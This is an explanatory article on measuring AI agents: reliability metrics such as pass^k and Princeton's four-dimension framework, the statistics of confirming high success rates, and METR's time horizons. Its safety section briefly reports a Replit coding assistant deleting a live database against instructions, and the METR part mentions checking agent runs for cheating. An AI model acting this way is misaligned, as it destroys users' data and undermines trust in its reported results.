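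Dhar and colleagues would drop the word "intelligence" altogether. They argue that only breadth of performance can be measured, and define the generality of a model M as

E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)], with the task t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is model M's score on task t, and Q is the population of tasks that matter. This view doesn't require assuming that an inner quality called intelligence causes the scores, or that a fixed set of tests represents it. One argument that intelligence-style tests mislead is that models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because popularity with voters doesn't measure breadth either.

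They support the view with a story about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for all three sports, one trains a robot for only two and it fails at the third, and the last looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" that explains performance in every sport. The last engineer is supposed to fail because no finite list of numbers could capture such different demands. But three numbers, one for skill at each sport, would capture them. The story shows that one can measure breadth without believing in a hidden ability, but not that no such ability exists. The Epoch index's success in fitting many scores with one number is at least a reason to keep looking for one.

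Dhar and colleagues also see that an average isn't enough, because a system that fails only on the hardest tasks can have the same mean as one that fails only on trivial ones. They plot success against difficulty and define a second measure, Γ = 1/S, where S is how widely the successes are spread along the difficulty scale. A system that does everything up to some level and nothing beyond it has a smaller S, and so a higher Γ, than one with scattered successes.

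By this formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond gets a Γ eight times as high as one whose limit is difficulty 4, although the second system can do everything the first can. Taken alone, Γ therefore makes sense only for comparing systems of similar ability.

The harder problem is defining Q, the population of tasks. A consultancy could describe its tasks fairly well by sampling last year's forty reports. For general intelligence, Q would have to cover everything an educated person might reasonably take on, and nobody has drawn a random sample from that. Benchmark makers choose tasks that they can write down and grade, so an average score across existing benchmarks reflects performance on the kinds of work that are easiest to test.

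## How is reliability measured apart from average success?

Suppose two agents take the same ten-task test many times. Agent A always solves the same seven tasks and fails the other three, while Agent B solves each task 70% of the time. Most benchmarks report the average success rate, which is 70% for both. A firm using A could learn which seven tasks to give it, but a firm using B would have to check all of its work, because B could fail any task on any attempt.

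Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, not how often it succeeds on average. To measure it, the system must attempt each task more than once.

### All of the attempts, or any of them

Two measures with confusingly similar names use repeated attempts. pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If *p* is the success rate on a task and the attempts are independent,

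pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts *k* | Agent A, either measure | Agent B, pass^k | Agent B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 49% | 91% |
| 4 | 70% | 24% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 70% | 6% | 99.99% |

Extra attempts make no difference to A, while B looks nearly perfect on one measure and nearly useless on the other.

pass@k suits work in which a failed attempt costs little and someone can recognise a success, such as the search for a proof that a program can check. It also suits a safety regulator worried about a determined attacker. pass^k suits work in which every attempt has consequences, such as paying refunds.

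Pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, was designed for work much like handling refunds. Yao, Shinn, Razavi and Narasimhan introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench (tau-bench), which tests agents on customer service for an airline or an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules and changes records in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up as it should. Consistency matters because a real airline gets the same request from thousands of customers and has to treat them alike. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

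The average success rate alone doesn't determine pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds in all *k* runs of a task, averaged over tasks. For an average rate *P*, pass^k can be anywhere from P^k, when every task is equally likely to succeed, to *P*, when each task always succeeds or always fails. With an average of 70%, pass^8 could be anywhere from about 6% to 70%. Testers therefore run each task several times and calculate what share of the possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes. If a task succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. This method needs at least *k* runs per task, so five runs are too few to estimate pass^8.

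pass^k still mixes two things. An agent with a pass^8 of 6% might be as erratic as B, or it might solve 6% of tasks every time and the rest never.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure reliability separately from success. Its four categories come from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which a failure can kill people. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes when the conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence helps users foresee its failures. Safety is how much harm it does when something goes wrong, excluding deliberate attacks and the question of whether its goals are acceptable.

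They split these four dimensions into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results for 15 agents, averaged over two benchmarks:

| Dimension | Metric | What it compares | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | success or failure across runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | how often each type of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
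| | Order of actions | the sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | cost, time and number of steps | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with and without tool failures | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | accuracy before and after format changes | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | accuracy before and after rewording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
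| | Discrimination | confidence on successes and on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | confidence and outcome, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | how serious the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where *p* is again the success rate on a task. Agent A has a *p* of either 1 or 0, and both give 1, so its score is 1. Agent B has a *p* of 0.7 on every task, which gives 0.4², or 0.16. A coin toss would score 0. Put another way, two of B's runs on the same task have the same outcome 58% of the time, and 58% is 16% of the way from a coin toss's 50% to perfect agreement.

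Outcome consistency counts an agent that always fails a task as consistent, so it means little without the agent's accuracy beside it. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one of the two benchmarks, the least accurate agent (12.9% of answers right) and the most accurate (79.2%) both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

The formula corrects an earlier version that gave zero to any task on which the runs did not all agree. Under that version, an agent that succeeded four times in five scored no better than one that succeeded three times in five. Those two cases now score 0.36 and 0.04. The correction raised the scores, but a small number of runs can still make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is, because a few runs often agree by luck. Over five runs, agent B would score 0.33 on average, about twice its true score of 0.16. The Princeton researchers chose to describe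 the runs they had observed instead of estimating the long-run rate.

Princeton University's *Methodology* uses two metrics to compare an agent's actions, in successful runs only. One compares the mix of actions and the other their order. Suppose an agent searches, opens a page, searches again and then calculates in one run, but searches twice, opens the page and calculates in another. It scores 1 for mix because the actions are the same, and 0.5 for order because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in four steps. Resource consistency is e^(−v), where *v* is the average variation in cost, time and other resources as a share of their mean. If *v* is 30%, the score is 0.74.

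Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.9.

Predictability is measured from the agent's confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, so an agent that is 80% confident should succeed on 80% of such tasks. Discrimination is the AUROC of the agent's ratings, which shows how well they separate successes from failures (0.5 is chance). An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. If it succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always gives 70% as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check.

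The Brier score combines the two:

1 − average over tasks of (c − y)²

Here *c* is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. Only the Brier score counts towards the overall result, which is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness.

### The experiment

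The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues gave them 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one short answer, and people typically get more than 90% right. The researchers used only the airline tasks from τ-bench, and only 26 of those 50, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

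Every agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice for every model with that option. The remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding errors that depend on how busy the servers are.

To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, as a hurried person might type it, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. They changed the format of the data, such as by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. They also made tools fail with timeouts, server errors and refused connections. GPT-4o then read the records of the runs and judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

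### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, answered 52.5% of the GAIA questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, answered 76.2%. Overall reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 82.1% and reliability from 0.81 to 0.86. Across Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reliability improved modestly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

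Accuracy and reliability are measured in different units, so comparing their point gains directly can mislead. It is fairer to compare how much the remaining shortfall in each shrank. On GAIA, the newer Gemini model halved the rate of wrong answers, but its reliability shortfall shrank by less than a fifth. On τ-bench, failures fell by more than a third and the reliability shortfall by about a quarter. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, though the difference was small on τ-bench.

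Consistency had improved little. From run to run, all 15 agents were more consistent in the mix of actions they took than in the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Consistency also depended heavily on the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

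Most agents coped almost perfectly with tool failures, but few of the simulated failures reached them. The software simulated a fault on 20% of calls and, according to the published pseudocode, automatically retried each of those calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The chance that all three retries failed was 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, so only about 2% of all calls returned an error to the agent. A score near 1 on this test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a database that is down for an hour.

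Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, especially on GAIA. The agent with the highest overall reliability on that benchmark had a prompt robustness of 0.77, meaning its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when the same questions were worded more casually. Another agent lost only 4% of its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording has less effect on τ-bench because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different search.

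Newer models' confidence ratings matched their overall success rates more closely (calibration), but were not always better at separating successes from failures (discrimination). On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at identifying failures, and only those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Asking the agent would therefore give a consultancy little help in finding the four bad reports among its forty.

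In late November 2026, Princeton's tracker still had no results for any model released after May, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models. Some of these are much better than their predecessors at declining to answer short factual questions they would get wrong. It is unknown whether they can also judge their own work after a long task, or do the same task equally well five times in a row.

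### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a rule on about 6% of its τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, so it scored 0.97. Averaging this score with the other three dimensions would have raised its overall reliability from 0.86 to 0.89.

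Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. In 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent that did this on one task in a hundred would still have a safety score of 0.99, and including that score in the average would make the agent look more dependable. The researchers would treat any decline in safety as a reason to hold an agent back, however well it does otherwise.

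The safety score alone can also hide serious violations. An agent that commits a minor violation (weighted 0.25) on four tasks in a hundred scores 0.99, the same as an agent that destroys a database (weighted 1) on one task in a hundred. Few firms would consider the two equivalent, so the number of serious violations needs to appear alongside the score. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

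### Objections to the framework

It is often fine for an agent to reach a right answer by different paths. A researcher can read the Polish trade journals before the government statistics one year and after them the next without doing anything wrong, and an agent that can change its path may cope better when a website is down. The path matters more in a bank, where an auditor has to follow what the agent did. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out the path metrics where variety does no harm. This would barely change the results. Without those metrics, Gemini 3.5 Flash's consistency on GAIA would rise from 0.75 to about 0.77, and its overall reliability would stay at 0.84.

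Two benchmarks are not enough to support a general claim about agents, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench are too few to rank them precisely. For an agent that solves 80% of such tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is √(0.8 × 0.2/26), or about 8 percentage points, so the one-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on τ-bench is too small to show which is better. A public review of the preprint on PREreview points out that neither benchmark covers medicine, law or finance, where the requirements are stricter and agents may fail in other ways. The trend in accuracy and reliability across 15 models is better supported than any single comparison, but GPT-5.5's consistency differs so much between the two benchmarks that it is risky to assume a third would give similar results.

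The total weights the three dimensions equally by convention. On GAIA, this puts GPT-5.5 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.79 to 0.78. If consistency counted for half of the total and the other two dimensions for a quarter each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead by 0.77 to 0.74. The separate scores are more useful than the total because users have different priorities. A firm that reviews everything before it goes out might care most about predictability, while a firm that pays refunds automatically might care most about consistency.

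Rabanser and colleagues also describe their four dimensions as independent of capability. Agents A and B show that this is possible in principle, since they have the same accuracy but very different consistency. In the published results, though, accuracy and overall reliability are strongly correlated, at about 0.92 across the 15 agents, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

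The Brier score explains much of this. An agent that cannot predict which tasks it will get right, and states its average success rate *P* every time, scores 1 − P(1 − P). That is 0.75 for an agent that is right half the time and 0.91 for one that is right 90% of the time, even though the second is no better at predicting its own failures. Some of the improvement in reliability is therefore just improvement in accuracy, which makes the lag that the study found more striking. Robustness works the other way, because most agents were already near the maximum and had little room to improve.

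High average success guarantees high outcome consistency only near the top of the scale. An agent with an average success rate of *P* can't score below (2P − 1)² on outcome consistency, which is 0.16 at 70%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. A sceptic could therefore argue that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that harder benchmarks will keep appearing. Accuracy also doesn't measure how bad the remaining failures are or whether anyone can predict them.

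The accuracy an AI system needs depends on who checks its work. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the figure for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint. Below that, they think, unpredictable failures remain a problem. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent to a US government standards body in March, the researchers wrote that no current agent came close. The stricter of METR's usual time horizons requires only 80% success. High accuracy is even harder to reach on long tasks because errors add up over many steps.

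The post concedes that a straight line through the reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. It argues that this is unlikely, because going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This judgement is based on experience with other systems, and the study's data can't test it, since no agent was anywhere near 99%.

### How many runs it takes to confirm 99%

Suppose an agent completes every run in a test. If its true success rate were *s*, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be s^n. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is at least *s*, a tester needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

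n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(s)

For high success rates this is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Success rate to confirm | Runs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 |

In the Princeton study, the best result an agent could achieve on any task was five successes out of five, which rules out only success rates below 55%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a 99% success rate with the same confidence would take about 300 successes in a row. A consultancy that orders forty market reports a year would need seven and a half years of flawless reports to reach that number.

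These are minimum figures, because one failure raises the number of runs needed to show a 99% success rate from 299 to 473. Even an agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure, so a tester who wants to recognise such an agent has to plan for many more runs.

The calculation also assumes that each run is a fresh draw from the work the agent will do, which isn't true when testers repeat the same few tasks. An agent like A might always succeed on 99% of the requests customers make and always fail on the other 1%. A tester who picks 26 requests at random and runs each one a hundred times would then have a 77% chance of seeing 2,600 successes and no failures. That would be excellent evidence about those 26 requests but hardly any evidence about the rest. Testers should use most of their runs on different tasks to estimate success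 across a whole job, but they have to repeat some tasks to measure consistency. If a new version of the model or the scaffold changes the results, testers have to start the count again.

The grading has to be more accurate than the agent. If one stored answer in a hundred is wrong, a perfect agent will seem to fail 1% of the time, and no number of runs will confirm that it is 99.9% reliable. Current benchmarks can have much higher error rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 52.8% of the original τ-bench airline tasks but 71.8% of the subset without known errors. Wrong answer keys also distort measurements of calibration, because an agent that is rightly confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when that answer is marked wrong.

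Testing alone is impractical for confirming the strictest levels of reliability. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and confirming this by the same method would take three billion hours without one. Aviation standards therefore also require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, so that engineers can reason about what it will do in cases they haven't tested. Nobody can yet predict untested behavior this way for an agent built on a language model. A firm that wants to use one before it has completed 2,995 runs without a failure has to limit the damage a failure can do, either by having a person approve each refund or by making refunds reversible.

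## How long a task can a system complete?

An agent that always fixes a one-line bug may never finish a program that takes an engineer a week, so its success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks were. METR, which studies the length of tasks agents can complete, combines success rate and task length in a measure called a time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. GPT-4's 50% horizon is about four minutes, so METR expects it to complete about half of the tasks in METR's collection that take a skilled person four minutes.

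Unlike the scores in the Epoch index, a time horizon is measured in a natural unit: hours of human work. Most criticism of the metric concerns how METR arrives at those hours and what they measure.

### From tasks to a curve

METR first chooses the tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 collection, introduced in early 2026, has 228. Of these, 66 take people seconds, 157 come from a set called HCAST and mostly take minutes to hours, and five are long machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. Most of the 228 tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

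METR then times people on the tasks. It hires contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for finishing fastest. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one engineer succeeds in an hour and another in four, the length is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5.

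Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a few practice tasks, and runs the agent about six times on each test task, with a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them if necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the length at which the chance is 50%, and β, the slope, is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, this is the S-shaped logistic curve. On such an axis every doubling has the same width, so the step from one minute to two looks as big as the step from four hours to eight. METR picks the *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and reduces the weight of tasks that belong to a large family of similar ones. The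 horizons are the points where the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

### GPT-5 as an example

GPT-5 is now an old model, but its results show how the calculation works. When it came out in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Rearranging the formula gives the length of task for any success rate:

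t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With *p* at 0.8, the bracket is 1/4, so 25 = 137 · (1/4)^(1/β). Taking logarithms gives

β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 0.815

Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success are therefore multiplied by 2^(−0.815), or about 0.57. The same slope gives the rest of the curve:

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
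| 95% | 3.7 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |

A model with a horizon of over two hours would thus be 99% dependable only on tasks that take a person half a minute.

The half-minute figure is a fragile extrapolation. If the 80% horizon had been 20 minutes, the 99% point would be 14 seconds, and if it had been 30 minutes, the 99% point would be 54 seconds. If success instead decayed exponentially with task length, a curve through the same 50% point would put the 99% point at about two minutes.

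METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them, and a single broken task could noticeably change the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others, but it would still take about seven doublings to get from half a minute to one hour.

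### Half of the tasks or half of the attempts

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent completes the same half of them every time, or that it completes each of them half the time. METR checked this for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of these tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

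If a coin toss had decided the outcome of each run on each task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5 was therefore more like Agent A in the last section, which always solves the same seven tasks, than like Agent B, which might fail any of them.

The same pattern holds across the whole collection. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. For 83% of the pairs of system and task, all the runs had the same result. A logistic curve with independent runs would have predicted about 60%. Much of whether an agent succeeds must therefore depend on something other than how long the task takes a human. The time horizon alone doesn't show which two-hour tasks an agent always completes.

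### What the hours refer to

The hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, so they describe how hard the task is. People often misread them as how long an agent can work unattended. An agent may run all night on a task that a person could finish in a morning.

METR's contractors are also new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster. Suppose the analyst who wrote last year's oven report can update it in four hours because she remembers which Polish statistics leave out installation. A freelancer would need two days. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might well fail at her four-hour job, even if the report were a software task.

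METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks.

### How the tasks ran out

METR's first chart, published in March 2025, showed that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that most of the tasks used for the chart took contractors eight hours or less and that leading models could already complete many of them.

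With Time Horizon 1.1, METR tried to keep its task set hard enough to measure improving models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26.

Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for existing models, although the models themselves were the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so horizons appeared to grow about 6.9 times a year instead of 4.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

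| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4 |
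| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |

The model in the last row is near the limit of what the collection can measure. To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. No task in the collection took more than 30 hours, so the data did little to constrain the upper end of the interval, which reached 66 hours.

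METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with an upper bound of 98 hours, according to Natural 20's *The scariest chart in AI*. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so for the strongest models the penalty had stretched the horizon. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. (The other rows of the table date from before it.)

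Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also treats the 12-hour figure as rough in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because there are few very long tasks and their lengths are more often guesses. But in January she had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. Even if an estimate is too rough to rank two leading models, it can be good evidence that both are far ahead of last year's models.

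On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It was the last model METR added to that version of the chart.

### The November 2026 update

METR updated its chart on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title that these skills are getting harder to measure.

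According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

Before the update, forecasters estimated the horizons of newer models from their scores on the Epoch index. One such extrapolation, quoted in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. The old collection could not have tested this estimate because almost none of its tasks were that long.

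### Timing people on long tasks

Long tasks rarely have measured human times, because the measurements are expensive. At $50 to $100 an hour, one attempt at a 200-hour task, or five working weeks, would cost $10,000 to $20,000 before bonuses. METR typically uses about four attempts per task, so measuring one task would cost $40,000 to $80,000. Some of that money would go to failed attempts, whose times METR does not use. In HCAST, whose tasks are much shorter, 61% of attempts succeeded, and only 110 of 189 tasks had a successful attempt.

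For 29% of its 228 tasks, METR had no usable human time, so someone familiar with the work estimated how long the task would take. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares such estimates with measured times where both exist, and concludes that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours, or 64. Individual measured times are not much more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of about three, but averaging several helps.

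These errors probably make the best models' 50% horizons too long. The tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately those that someone overestimated, so they are probably shorter than METR's figures suggest. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. METR also added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. That suggested a reduction of about 30% for the leading models, but anything from 0 to 60% was plausible.

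Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose five engineers try a task, two finish in three hours, and the other three give up after eight. METR records three hours, although a typical engineer would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

The doubling time is much more stable, and moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If METR overstated every task's length by a factor of two, a reported rise in the horizon from two hours to four would really be a rise from one hour to two, which is still one doubling. Only a percentage error that changes with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have assigned its best engineers to the hardest tasks, which the public data can't rule out. Those tasks would then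 look too short compared with the rest, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does. The heavy use of estimates for long tasks is a similar risk, because an expert who has never watched anyone do a five-week job might misjudge its length in a way that doesn't apply to a ten-minute one.

Researchers can avoid this expense by estimating human times from how AI systems perform. *BRIDGE* (2026) derives a scale of task difficulty from models' results, calibrates it on tasks with known human times, and uses it to predict human times for new benchmarks. This could save a lot of money on tasks like those already timed. But it assumes that tasks that are harder for models take people longer, and human times are needed partly to test whether that holds for very long tasks.

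### Few tasks, of a kind developers train for

During most of 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's original collection had only 14 tasks in that range, so solving one more raises a model's success rate there by seven percentage points. The essay also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of the six between two and four, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. It suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking. If so, the model's one-hour horizon partly reflected a safety decision.

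METR largely agrees about the numbers. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty and accounts for it in its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in both directions. Readers who look at the intervals as well as the point estimates won't conclude much from one model's lead over another.

The essay's other concern is that the subjects of the HCAST tasks are public and are largely those developers most want their models to be good at. A company could train its models on thousands of similar cybersecurity and machine-learning problems without ever seeing METR's, and their horizon would rise faster than their ability at other work.

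About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are fully public, including all five from RE-Bench. When METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, most changed by 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done so well on the RE-Bench problems. It succeeded every time on one that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR points out that the model is also strong on other problems that involve making a program faster or more accurate.

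That is a reasonable answer to the suspicion of contamination, but it supports the essay's broader point, because a few problems of a kind that suited one model accounted for nearly five hours of its time horizon.

### The choice of curve

METR's logistic curve is a convenient summary of the results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to mathematical programming puzzles, points out that the curve does not describe how a model's reasoning breaks down as problems get harder.

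A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% later. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper. The 80% horizon rose, as one would expect, nearly doubling to more than two hours.

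METR tried eleven alternatives, including simple moving averages and curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the results differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. Most reasonable changes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models and raised their 80% horizons, but both generally stayed within the published intervals.

METR also tested which curves best predicted results on held-back families of tasks, and the best was a logistic curve with the same slope β for every model. If all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about how reliable a particular model is.

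*How to game the METR plot* makes the stronger claim that the logistic curve more or less guarantees an exponential trend. Its author estimated horizons from each model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks it had solved, and got much the same straight line on a logarithmic chart. A METR researcher replied in the comments that other curves, including a deliberately silly one, also produce an exponential trend. The researcher attributed the trend to the data, because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length, models' raw scores improve at a roughly steady rate, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks. The author accepted that the choice of curve probably doesn't matter for the trend.

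### Whether a doubling always means the same

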